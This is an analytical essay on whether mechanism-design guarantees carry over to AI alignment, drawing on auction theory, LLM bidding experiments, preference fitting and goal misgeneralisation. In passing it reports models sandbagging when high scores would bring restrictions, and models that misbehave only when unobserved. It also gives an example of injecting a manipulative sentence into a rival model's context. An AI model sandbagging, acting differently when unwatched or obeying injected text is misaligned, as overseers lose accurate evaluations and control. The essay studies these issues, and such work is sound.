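# Do mechanism-design guarantees carry over to AI alignment?

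## What a mechanism-design guarantee promises and assumes

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules under which self-interested agents do what the rule-maker wants. A game theorist usually takes a game as given and works out how rational players would play it, whereas a mechanism designer starts from a desired result, such as selling a broadcasting licence to the firm that can make the best use of it, and looks for a game whose players would bring it about. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns agents' reports or actions into outcomes and rewards. The *designer* is whoever chooses the mechanism, such as an auctioneer, a government or an AI developer.

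Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, traces mechanism design to papers that Leonid Hurwicz wrote between 1960 and 1973. Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for laying the field's foundations. Novikov also writes that since 2023 learning AI systems have both participated in mechanisms and designed them. The field appeals to people who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend) because economists have studied agents with hidden goals and information for sixty years. An AI developer faces a similar problem, wanting good behaviour from a system whose goals and abilities nobody can observe directly.

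### A second-price auction

Three bidders want a painting. It is worth 10 to the first, 8 to the second and 3 to the third, and each knows only their own value. Each submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder gets the painting and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid what the painting is worth to them, the first bidder wins, pays 8 and gains 2, while the other two pay nothing.

No other bid ever does better for the first bidder than 10, which is what the painting is worth to them, and some do worse. Their bid decides only whether they win. If they do win, they pay $h$, the highest of the other bids. Bidding 12 instead of 10 changes the result only when $h$ lies between 10 and 12, and then they pay, say, 11 for a painting worth 10 to them. Bidding 7 changes the result only when $h$ lies between 7 and 10, and then they miss a painting they could have bought for less than it is worth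 to them. With the numbers above, $h$ is 8, so a bid of 7 loses them a gain of 2.

A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is best for an agent whatever the others do, so a bidder who has one doesn't need to predict what rivals will do. In an auction where the winner pays their own bid, the first bidder would instead like to bid just over 8, which requires guessing what the second bidder will do. The second-price rule gives the painting to the person who values it most, and the auctioneer doesn't need to know anyone's value in advance.

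### Types, equilibrium and the revelation principle

An agent's *type* is its private facts: its preferences, its information and, for AI systems, its capabilities. In the auction the types are 10, 8 and 3. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* when honest (and, where the agents also act, obedient) behaviour is each agent's best choice. There are two strengths of this. Write $U(s,z;t)$ for the payoff that an agent of true type $t$ gets by reporting $s$ when the others report $z$. A mechanism has the stronger property, *dominant-strategy* incentive compatibility, when

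$$U(t,z;t)\;\ge\;U(s,z;t)$$

for every true type $t$, every possible lie $s$ and every set of reports $z$ from the others. It is *Bayesian* incentive compatible if the same inequality holds on average, given the agent's beliefs about the others' types and supposing that the others tell the truth. Truth-telling is then an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone, and an agent who expects the others to lie may have good reason to lie too.

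Truthful reporting can be an equilibrium without being a dominant strategy, as an auction in which the winner pays their own bid shows. Take two bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and suppose one of them always bids half their value. The other, with value $v$, wins with a bid of $b$ with probability $b/5$ and so expects to gain $(v-b)\,b/5$, which is largest at $b=v/2$. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to bid half their value. Now suppose the auctioneer asks each bidder for their value and bids half of it for them. If the rival reports truthfully, a bidder who reports $r$ expects to gain $(v-r/2)\,r/10$, which is largest at $r=v$. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium, with the same winner and price as before. It is not dominant, because a bidder with value 10 who knew that the rival had reported 2 would do better to report 3 and pay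 1.5 than to report 10 and pay 5.

That service is an example of the *revelation principle*. If agents reach an outcome in the equilibrium of some mechanism, they can also reach it in a mechanism where they report their types truthfully. The proof starts from the original mechanism and its equilibrium, in which each type has its own strategy. It then constructs a new mechanism that asks every agent for its type and carries out that type's strategy on the agent's behalf. An honest agent gets exactly what it got before. An agent that claims a false type gets what it would have got in the original mechanism by copying that type's strategy. Since the original play was an equilibrium, copying would not have made the agent better off, so lying in the new mechanism doesn't either.

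Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, prove a version of the revelation principle for AI agents that act as well as report. In their mechanism, an agent reports its type and receives a recommended plan of action. Incentive compatibility has to rule out double deviations, in which an agent lies about its type and then disobeys the recommendation. The same copying argument works under one extra condition: an agent that can claim to be a given type must also have been able to send every message that type could send in the original mechanism. Otherwise, some lies in the new mechanism would have no counterpart in the original, and the original equilibrium could not rule them out.

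The principle covers only outcomes that some mechanism can achieve in equilibrium. If no mechanism can achieve an outcome, asking for honesty will not achieve it either. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes incentive compatibility in light of the principle as a "free lunch", which is accurate only within that limit. There may also be equilibria besides the truthful one. In the painting auction, suppose the third bidder bids 20 and the other two bid 0. The third bidder wins and pays nothing, and neither rival can gain by outbidding 20. This is also an equilibrium, but the painting does not go to the bidder who values it most. Bergemann and colleagues require only that the outcome they want be *an* equilibrium, and leave the harder task of making every equilibrium a good one to later work.

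### Six assumptions

The argument for bidding 10 depends on assumptions that are easy to miss. They are clearest when we consider, one at a time, what happens if each fails.

| Assumption | What has to be true | How the painting auction goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable agents | The agent that reports is the agent that lives with the outcome, and the mechanism does not rewrite how it chooses | Somebody replaces the first bidder between the bid and the sale, so the person who bid has no gain of 2 to protect |
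| Fixed payoffs | Each agent's valuation of outcomes exists before the mechanism starts and does not move with the questions, the wording or the payments | Taking part makes the bidder want the painting more, and there is no single true value to write down |
| Known actions | The designer's list of what agents can do is complete | A bidder who can walk off with the painting has no need to bid |
| No side agreements | Agents make no deals with one another, or with outsiders, that the mechanism leaves out | The first bidder pays the second to stay away, and the price falls from 8 to 3 |
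| Commitment | The designer keeps to the announced rules after seeing the reports | The auctioneer reads the bids and invents a rival offer of 9.99 |
| Agents who find the equilibrium | Agents work out, or learn, the strategy that the theorem picks out | A bidder who misses the argument bids 7 and loses |

The proof directly uses the first three assumptions and commitment. Its central step, that the price is $h$ whatever the winner bid, assumes that the auctioneer keeps her word. Comparing payoffs makes sense only if there is the same bidder throughout, with one value and no available action except bidding.

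The other two assumptions are that bidders don't collude and that they find the equilibrium. Bidding 10 is best for the first bidder acting alone even if the rivals collude with each other. The proof fails for a bidder who joins a deal, because it leaves out side payments that depend on the bid, and these are part of that bidder's payoff. The proof doesn't rely on bidders finding the equilibrium. It establishes which bid is best, but predicting that people will make that bid requires the further assumption that they see it or arrive at it by chance. This is a fairly weak assumption in a second-price auction. It is a strong one in the halving example, where each bidder must know how the other's value is distributed and expect the other to bid half their value. This is why a Bayesian guarantee is weaker than a dominant-strategy one, and many results that researchers would like to apply to AI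 are Bayesian.

*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists open problems in applying the theory to AI systems that closely match the table. Reinforcement learning can change an AI system's utility function in response to its earlier actions, which most economic models do not allow for. A capable system may have actions that its overseers did not anticipate, and its rationality is limited in unknown ways. AI systems may also be able to show one another their source code or written reasoning, which would let them make credible promises to each other that humans could not. These promises belong under side agreements in the table, because commitment there refers to the designer's commitment.

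### Who the agent is

The theory has two different uses in alignment. In one, the AI system is the agent the developer wants to steer. Its type is what it wants, knows and can do. Its report is anything the developer bases decisions on, such as a score in a safety test, and its reward is a training score or a permission. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson say that principal-agent research and AI alignment share a question: how to get agents to try to do what we want.

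When an AI agent is sold commercially, the "agent" in a mechanism-design model could be either the AI or the company that provides it. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) models an AI agent as maximising the user's payment minus the cost of doing the task, and acknowledges that this partly conflates AI agents with their providers. A company that charges by the task has revenue and costs, so a contract that pays for results may well influence what the company does. But evidence that the company responds to payment is not evidence that the AI model inside its product does, or vice versa.

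In the second use, the agents are people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers commonly ask people to compare a model's answers, fit a score to the comparisons and train the model to score well. The people who give the feedback may have a stake in the result. Suppose three of them rate how cautious a model should be on a scale from 0 to 10, their true ideals are 2, 4 and 6, and the developer takes the average. Honest reports give 4, but the third rater can move the average to 5.33, much nearer to 6, by reporting 10. If the developer takes the median instead, honest reports again give 4, and the third rater can't gain by misreporting, because any report of 4 or more leaves the median unchanged and any lower report moves it further from 6. The median is a standard incentive-compatible rule for preferences with a single peak. People fit the theory's assumptions rather better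 than the agents in the first use, but the assumption of fixed payoffs is less safe than it looks, because the trained model may change the preferences of the people it talks to regularly.

### Can a trained model be the agent in the theorem?

Zhang and colleagues argue for the first use as a research programme. They argue that existing alignment methods fit a system to objectives chosen during development, but the system is then used in a society where needs differ between settings. They propose changing the rules around the agents and leaving the agents' goals alone. In their example, two agents each want as much cake as possible, and the user wants an equal split. The user decrees that whoever cuts the cake chooses second. An agent that cuts it 70 to 30 ends up with the 30, so it cuts the cake in half without either agent having come to care about fairness.

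To do this at scale they would have a computer search for the rules. The search minimises a loss of the form

$$-F(g,c)+\alpha\sum_k \text{regret}_k,$$

where $g$ is the rule that allocates outcomes, $c$ the rule that sets payments, $F$ the social value of the result (fairness, say), and $\text{regret}_k$ the most that agent $k$ could gain by behaving as if it had a different reward function. Driving regret close to zero gives approximate incentive compatibility. This is a proposal, and the weak spot is in the regret term. One computes it from a reward function that one *takes* the agent to maximise. If the trained system does not maximise that function, a regret of zero is a true fact about some other agent. The authors see the difficulty: assumptions of rationality and utility maximisation, they write, "may not fully apply to AI agents".

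Bergemann and colleagues offer what they call a functionalist reply. An auctioneer can raise revenue without knowing how a brain produces a bid, and they argue that a designer can likewise study how an AI system responds to incentives without knowing what happens inside the network. In their own model, the designer knows neither the agent's goals nor its abilities. (UK AISI funds the work.) They offer three readings of an AI system's "preferences". Literally, preferences are whatever training has reinforced. Metaphorically, they are shorthand for a stable pattern of choices, with no claim about anything inside the system. Normatively, they are a standard of coherence that systems competing in markets should come to meet, because an incoherent system would lose money to its rivals.

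They cite two experiments for the metaphorical reading. Chen and colleagues, in *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (2023), found that GPT's choices in allocation problems often pass standard tests of consistency. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), found that larger models' choices between pairs of options are more transitive and better fit a utility function. Consistent answers to a questionnaire show that some utility function fits those answers, but a mechanism-design guarantee also requires the same function to govern the agent later, when it acts on what it reported. On the normative reading, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the benchmark itself, drawing on arguments that a rational agent, human or artificial, need not obey expected utility theory.

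Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* challenges this whole picture most directly. In training, a model produces outputs, a program scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model never sees the score, so people are wrong to speak as if it received a reward, liked it and set out to earn more. Ringer compares training to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding those that do and killing those that don't. After enough generations, this produces a dog that sits on command, although no dog was ever given a biscuit for sitting. Ringer therefore recommends looking at reinforcement learning "through the lens of selection, not the lens of incentivisation". This change of view led Ringer to doubt an earlier assumption that models are strongly goal-directed by default.

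The difference has consequences that one can calculate. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model picks output $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, and training shifts the internal score behind $a$, on average, in proportion to

$$\pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a)-\bar r\bigr),$$

where $r(a)$ is the reward for $a$ and $\bar r$ the average reward. Let a model produce A 99.9% of the time, for a reward of 1, and B 0.1% of the time, for a reward of 10. An agent that knew the schedule and wanted reward would switch to B at once. In training, the push towards B carries the factor 0.001, and in a run of 500 samples there is a 61% chance that B never turns up, in which case its reward has no effect whatever. The auction proof compares the bid an agent makes with every bid it could have made. Selection compares only the outputs that occurred.

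The assumption that agents are stable fails in training almost by definition, because the purpose of training is to change the agent. Training several models at once adds another problem. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a learner can treat the other agents as a fixed part of its environment while they are frozen, but not in a run where all of them are changing. He also lists, among known results, that learners who adjust without knowing one another's payoffs have no general guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium, where each strategy is a best reply to the rest. This counts against the assumption that agents find the equilibrium.

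*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that this removes nothing from the economists' programme. On this view, utility maximisation is a better model of language-model agents than of people, because developers explicitly train and deploy the agents to optimise objectives. The argument does not answer Ringer's point, because it assumes that an agent trained on an objective pursues that objective, which is the claim in dispute.

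A better answer keeps the mathematics but drops the assumption that the agent deliberates. *Alignment as Equilibrium Design*, an essay that argues for designing incentives instead of relying only on inspecting a model's values, grants that a language model is a policy, a mapping from prompts to probable continuations, with no explicit utility function. The essay uses "incentives" to mean selection pressure on policies. Bergemann and colleagues also allow for such selection. They note that if developers retrain the models they catch misbehaving and keep the rest, the remaining models may misbehave only when unobserved, even if no model planned this. Biologists have long applied game theory to animals without assuming that the animals deliberate.

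But selection needs variation and many rounds, and it adapts policies to the rules in force during those rounds. A policy shaped this way responds to a new rule only so far as that rule resembles the old ones, whereas a bidder who deliberates can respond as soon as the rule is announced. This argument therefore gives little support to designing a new mechanism for each new setting, as Zhang and colleagues would like.

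Ringer's argument is also about training, and it has less force against a finished model, whose parameters no longer change but which can read a new rule in its prompt. Bergemann and colleagues cite tests in which models underperformed on purpose after being told that a high score would bring restrictions, which looks much like a response to an incentive. Within one conversation, it is reasonable to assume that agents are stable, but doubtful that their payoffs are fixed. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) objects that the same model ranks the same options differently under different prompts, so it lacks the fixed type that the classical theorems require. Bergemann and colleagues accept this point and suggest reading their results as conditional on the prompt. The theorems then still hold, but they are less useful to the designer, who rarely controls the whole prompt. Users write part of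 it, and other parts come from documents and web pages that the model reads while it works.

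## Language models as bidders and choosers

Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction, yet people in laboratories often don't do it. When John Kagel and Dan Levin ran such auctions in 1993 and paid subjects according to their results, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value, 27% were at it and 6% were below. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares these and other human results with the bids of language models.

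The assumption that agents find the equilibrium therefore fails for people even when they don't need to predict anyone else's behaviour. It fails less badly when the auctioneer runs the same auction as an *ascending clock*. The price rises from zero, and at each step every remaining bidder chooses to stay or leave for good. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. If everyone stays until the price reaches their value, the winner and the price are the same as with honest sealed bids.

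### When a dominant strategy is obvious

Shengwu Li proposed an explanation in 2017. Write $u(S,z)$ for an agent's payoff from strategy $S$ when the others do $z$. Ordinary dominance compares two strategies against the same $z$. $S$ is *obviously* dominant if, at every point where $S$ and an alternative $S'$ first diverge,

$$\min_{z} u(S,z)\;\ge\;\max_{z} u(S',z),$$

where $z$ ranges over everything the others might do that is consistent with having reached that point. The worst result of following the strategy has to be at least as good as the best result of departing from it. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if honest play is obviously dominant for every agent.

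A sealed bid fails this test. Suppose the painting is worth 10 to a bidder. If they bid 10, the worst outcome is a gain of nothing. If they bid 12, the best outcome is that nobody else bids and they get the painting free, a gain of 10. Bidding 12 never beats bidding 10 against the same rival bids, but to see this the bidder has to hold those bids fixed and work through the cases. In a clock auction they can skip that reasoning. While the price is 6, leaving gains nothing, and staying with a plan to leave at 10 gains nothing at worst. Once the price has passed 10, leaving still gains nothing and staying can only lose money.

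Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch tested the clock's features separately in 2022. According to *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), they found that people bid better when they saw a rising clock and when they learned that rivals had left, but that making decisions one at a time had no significant effect of its own. Li's definition may therefore identify formats that people play well without fully explaining why.

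### Language models at auction

Shah and colleagues ran auctions among three bidders, all played by the same model. Each bidder received a private value and an instruction to maximise expected profit. The table gives the average distance between the actual bid and the bid theory predicts, as a percentage of the average predicted bid. The human figures are approximate, because the researchers reconstructed them from published summary statistics.

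| Format | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays own bid, independent values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 |
| Second price, independent values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Second price, values that tend to rise together | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Clock, exits hidden, values that tend to rise together | 5.8 | 0.5 | too few bids | 1.3 | no bids |
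| Clock, exits visible, values that tend to rise together | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | too few bids | no bids |

Like people, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash do far worse when the winner pays their own bid, where the best bid depends on what rivals will do, than when they have a dominant strategy. The difference between a Bayesian guarantee and a dominant-strategy one therefore matters in practice. Clock auctions also help these models wherever there are enough bids to judge. But the models' mistakes often go in the opposite direction from people's. In the second-price auction with independent values, 81% of GPT-4o's inaccurate bids were too low, as were all of Gemini's. A much smaller model, Llama-3-8B, missed by at least 38% in every private-value format.

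GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly as theory predicts. In the clock auction, it stated the dominant strategy and never completed the step-by-step procedure. It did much worse in common-value auctions, where the item is worth the same to everyone and each bidder has only a noisy estimate of that value. The winner is usually the bidder who overestimated most, so a sensible bidder accounts for the fact that winning suggests their estimate was too high. GPT-5-mini's deviation was 30% when the winner paid their own bid and 15% under the second-price rule. The benchmark in these auctions is based on profit, so these figures are not strictly comparable with those in the table, but they are clearly not close to zero.

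Economists often add that agents who can't deduce an equilibrium may learn it by playing. Shah and colleagues tested this by repeating sealed-bid auctions and showing the bidders earlier results, and found no meaningful improvement.

The plans that models wrote before bidding suggest what went wrong. Zhu and colleagues collected almost 22,000 of them, mostly from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, all released in 2024 or early 2025. The most common plan in the second-price auction was to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when the winner pays their own bid, but models did it whatever the payment rule. GPT-4o bid on average 0.82 of its value when the winner paid the highest bid, 0.88 when the winner paid the second-highest and 0.88 when the winner paid the third-highest. Its bids hardly changed, although with three bidders and evenly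 spread values the equilibrium bid triples across these rules, from two-thirds of value to the full value to twice the value. Changing the payment rule will therefore do little to change the behaviour of such a bidder, even if it has a stable value and wants profit.

### The wording of the rules

Zhu and colleagues also varied the instructions while keeping the auction the same. Values ranged from 0 to 49 dollars. With the standard instructions, the four older models' sealed bids had an average error of 3.20 dollars. Adding a short explanation that the bid determines whether you win, not what you pay, cut the error to 1.95 dollars. Giving the same explanation and also setting out the two possible outcomes cut it to 1.29 dollars. Both improvements are statistically significant as planned comparisons, but they fall just short of the 5% threshold after a correction for all twenty wordings tested.

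Prompting the model to think more strategically did not help. When told to consider the worst case for each bid, it wrote a lot about worst cases in its plans, but its bids were about as inaccurate as before. Asking it what the other bidders would do raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93. Telling it to be risk-averse raised the error to $4.71, although truthful bidding is a dominant strategy for any bidder who prefers more money to less, regardless of risk aversion.

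The same researchers ran a further test on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the standard rules, these models' bids missed the truthful bid by an average of 3 cents, so a better explanation had little room to improve them. The researchers then reworded the second-price payment rule. Bidders read that their "price to win" would be the highest bid placed by any other player, and that they would win and pay this price if they bid more. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid truthfully, but Claude Sonnet 5 went from exact truthfulness to an average error of 8.7 dollars.

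In 145 of its plans, mostly written under this wording, Claude Sonnet 5 mistook the auction for one in which the winner pays their own bid, and correctly derived the equilibrium for that auction. In that equilibrium, each of three bidders offers two-thirds of their value. Since the average value was 24.5 dollars, following it would produce an average error of about 8.2 dollars.

Capable models therefore find the equilibrium of a second-price auction in its familiar form, and evidence from 2024 models should not count against them in that case. But the proof for that auction is in textbooks. A new mechanism for controlling an AI system will have an unfamiliar description and no published solution, so the reworded auction and the common-value auction are better guides to how models would play it.

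### Fitting a utility function to a model

In an auction experiment, the experimenter assigns the bidder its value. Outside the laboratory, a mechanism has to work with the model's own preferences, and the guarantee requires these to be stable enough to count as a type. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, provide the main evidence that such preferences exist. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers to estimate the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

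They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{s}\right),\qquad s=\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}.$$

Here $\Phi(k)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $k$. If the means are 1 apart and both spreads are 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time. The researchers find the means and spreads that best match the recorded choices, then check how well these predict choices left out of the fit.

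Prediction and transitivity both improved as models grew. The chance that three outcomes formed a cycle, with $x$ preferred to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% if choices were made by coin toss. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the average utility of its possible results. The largest models named their highest-utility outcome a little over 60% of the time when asked open questions with no list of options.

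This is good evidence that a model's choices are consistent when the question is asked in one way. It is weaker evidence about inconsistency caused by the format, because pooling the two orders of the options hides some of it. A model that always answered "A" would appear to choose each outcome half the time, so it would look indifferent in the fit. The forced choice matters too. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues do not replicate when a model may answer that it is indifferent.

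In their own experiments, Khan and colleagues measured how much survey answers depend on presentation. They put questions from international opinion surveys to five leading models, reversing the order of the answer scale or asking for a number instead of a worded answer. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. That is a serious problem for describing a model's cultural outlook, though a survey answer on a four-point scale is a noisier measure than thousands of paired choices.

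A more damaging result for mechanism design is that a model's choices between paired options can change with the task it is doing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same pairs, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. No prompt told the model to play a character. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, and 37% of the comparisons between two tasks showed a statistically significant difference in the choices. Changing the task had a far larger effect than rephrasing the question or adding randomness to the sampling.

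A second experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes. Broad rankings between categories held when the task changed, but rankings within a category often did not. Exchange rates, meaning how much of one good the model would give up for another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. In the country experiment, the most capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most sensitive to the task, and the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least sensitive. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' findings. A more capable model may be both more consistent within a setting and better at distinguishing between settings.

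Two other papers question the fitted utilities on different grounds. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the assumption that a model has one ranking and departs from it only through random noise. Its tests hold the prompt and the order of the options fixed, so neither can explain the remaining intransitivity. If several rankings coexist within a single prompt, the model may have no single type to report even for that prompt. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) refits Thurstonian utilities and argues that there is a gap between those utilities and behaviour. Such a gap would matter more to a designer than a few preference cycles, because a reward that a model ranks highly in a questionnaire is useless if offering it doesn't change what the model does.

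### Preferences conditional on the prompt

Bergemann and colleagues respond to such evidence by interpreting their results as conditional on the prompt. The same model then has one type when told to make a million dollars and another when told to write a school essay.

The second-price rule doesn't require the auctioneer to know anyone's value, so an agent's value can differ from one prompt to the next, as long as the same prompt governs both the bid and the use of the prize. A mechanism that relies only on broad rankings might also work after a change of task, but one that sets a payment from an exchange rate probably would not. Suppose tests show that an agent will give up one unit of X for two of Y, and the designer offers three to be safe. If the rate moves by the median factor that Trhlik and colleagues found, the agent may require almost five.

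The reply doesn't cover a model that has several rankings under one prompt, and it also creates a problem for the revelation principle. The copying argument behind the principle assumes that agents have the same types in the original game and the new mechanism, but the description of a mechanism is part of the prompt. If preferences depend on the prompt, changing the mechanism can change the types, and then the argument doesn't show that the new mechanism reproduces the original outcome. The designer would have to show separately that the new wording doesn't change preferences.

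Bids alone can't show whether an agent is acting on its preferences or misunderstanding the equilibrium. A bid of 20 could come from an honest bidder who values the item at 20, or from one who values it at 30 but misunderstands the rule and bids two-thirds of that value. The two cases call for different remedies. Experimenters can tell them apart in laboratory auctions only because they assign the bidders' values themselves.

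Time adds another difficulty. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, an agent reports its type, receives a private signal about the world and then acts. The signal can change what the agent believes, but its payoffs stay as they were when it reported. A language model receives such signals as text, in emails, search results or files, and text can also change what it chooses between the same two options. The model that acts may then have a different type from the one that reported, even though nobody has retrained it. (Training can change preferences too, and more permanently.)

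The problem is worst when somebody else chooses the text. The designer then needs truthful reporting to be best for every type that an outsider could produce, including whichever is worst for her. Suppose two models bid in a second-price auction, with values of 30 and 27. If both bid honestly, the first wins and the second gains nothing. Now suppose the second bidder's owner slips a sentence urging caution into the first model's context, and it lowers that model's bid by 4.7, the average shortfall that Zhu and colleagues measured with their risk-averse instruction. The second bidder then wins, pays 25.3 and gains 1.7. Truthful bidding is still dominant for both, but the proof doesn't cover moves that change how a rival bids. Zhu and colleagues put their instruction among the rules, where a model would be expected to follow it. A newer model might well ignore the same sentence in a stranger's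 email, but that would depend on the model's resistance to manipulation, to which the auction rule contributes nothing.

An obviously strategy-proof format such as the clock auction offers some protection, because it leaves less for the agent to work out from the description. Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped out of the clock auction within 50 cents of its value on average, whether or not its plan stated the right rule. Wording still affected a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped out an average of 49 cents from its value under one description of the auction, and 2.12 dollars from it when the description said the bidders' values were related.

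The designer can also test the exact wording she plans to use and keep outside text away from the agent between its report and the outcome. This is easy enough for a bidding program, but an agent that answers email or searches the web can't work under that restriction, because most of its job is reading what other people have written.

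## Training rewards that change the agent

A training reward is very different from an auctioneer's price because training makes lasting changes to the model. The notation is similar, since economists write a price and machine-learning researchers write a reward as a number attached to an action.

In the painting auction, the first bidder pays 8 and goes on thinking that the painting is worth 10. The price influenced what they did and left what they wanted alone. Bergemann and colleagues treat rewards for AI agents in the same way. An agent that takes action $a$ when the state of the world is $\theta$ gets

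$$u(a,\theta)+R(a,\theta),$$

where $u$ is its own payoff and $R$ is the reward that the designer attaches. She chooses $R$ and has to live with $u$. If the agent gains 3 by cutting a corner, a reward of 4 for doing the job properly is enough to stop it, and it will cut the corner again as soon as the reward stops.

They mention post-training, in which developers reinforce the behaviour they want, as an example of such a reward schedule. But developers usually stop giving rewards once they release a model, and they expect the good behaviour to continue. If rewards were only payments, the good behaviour would end when the rewards did. When training works, it does so by changing whatever serves as $u$.

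### One update, worked through

*Policy-gradient* methods are a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms that adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Suppose a model with parameters $w$ takes action $a$ in situation $x$ with probability $\pi_w(a\mid x)$ and receives reward $r$. The algorithm then changes the parameters to

$$w+\eta\,(r-b)\,\nabla_w\log\pi_w(a\mid x).$$

The gradient $\nabla_w\log\pi_w(a\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes $a$ more likely in $x$. The step size is $\eta$, and $b$ is a baseline, often the average reward. As in the simpler formula that illustrated Ringer's argument, the reward enters only as a multiplier on the change.

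The agent uses the same parameters in every situation, so a reward earned in one changes its behaviour in others. For example, in a small model, an agent can go left or right, and reaching a coin earns a reward of 10. The agent has two weights, $c$ and $d$. A direction scores $c$ if the coin lies that way, and right scores an additional $2d$. The factor of 2 makes "right" a stronger signal than "coin", as if it were easier to see. The agent goes right with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the score for right minus the score for left.

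In training, the coin is always on the right. Both weights start at zero, so the agent goes right half the time and earns 5 on average. Suppose it goes right and collects 10. The gradient is 0.5 for $c$ and 1 for $d$, so with a baseline of 5 and a step size of 0.4, $c$ rises to 1 and $d$ to 2. The score for going right is now ahead by $1+4=5$, so the agent goes right 99% of the time.

The agent has only ever been rewarded for reaching a coin. But if the coin is now placed on the left, moving right scores 4 and moving left scores 1, so the agent walks away from the coin 95% of the time.

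### A fixed reward and the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced this failure in a real learning system in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any reward. They always put the coin against a wall at the right-hand end of the level during training, but placed it at random in the test levels.

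The trained agent still dodged the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the rewarded goal. They also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right, and the evidence favoured moving right. The coin still had some effect, because the agent missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

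Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent came to pursue the coin when it kept learning in the new levels without any reward information there. The researchers did not change the reward for reaching the coin in any of these experiments.

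Langosco and colleagues' other games make it less likely that one odd level design explains this. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. They trained another agent where keys were scarce, rewarding it only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, even though the surplus keys earned it no reward.

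A payoff function that rewards collecting coins and one that rewards moving right predict the same actions in every CoinRun training level, so either would pass every check a mechanism designer ran against training behaviour. The part of the algorithm that acts and the part that predicts future reward, called the critic, also learned different stand-ins for the coin, so there was no single mistaken goal to discover.

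### Does a trained model want its reward?

The CoinRun agent learned to pursue a goal other than reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we should expect this in general. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods in which the agent doesn't plan with an explicit model of the world. Turner writes that in these methods reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those computations need not have been about reward.

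Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press updates the robot, strengthening whatever was going on inside it as it tidied, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button. It could press the button itself, but it can foresee that this would train it to press buttons and leave the rubbish on the floor, which a robot that cares about tidying has no reason to want.

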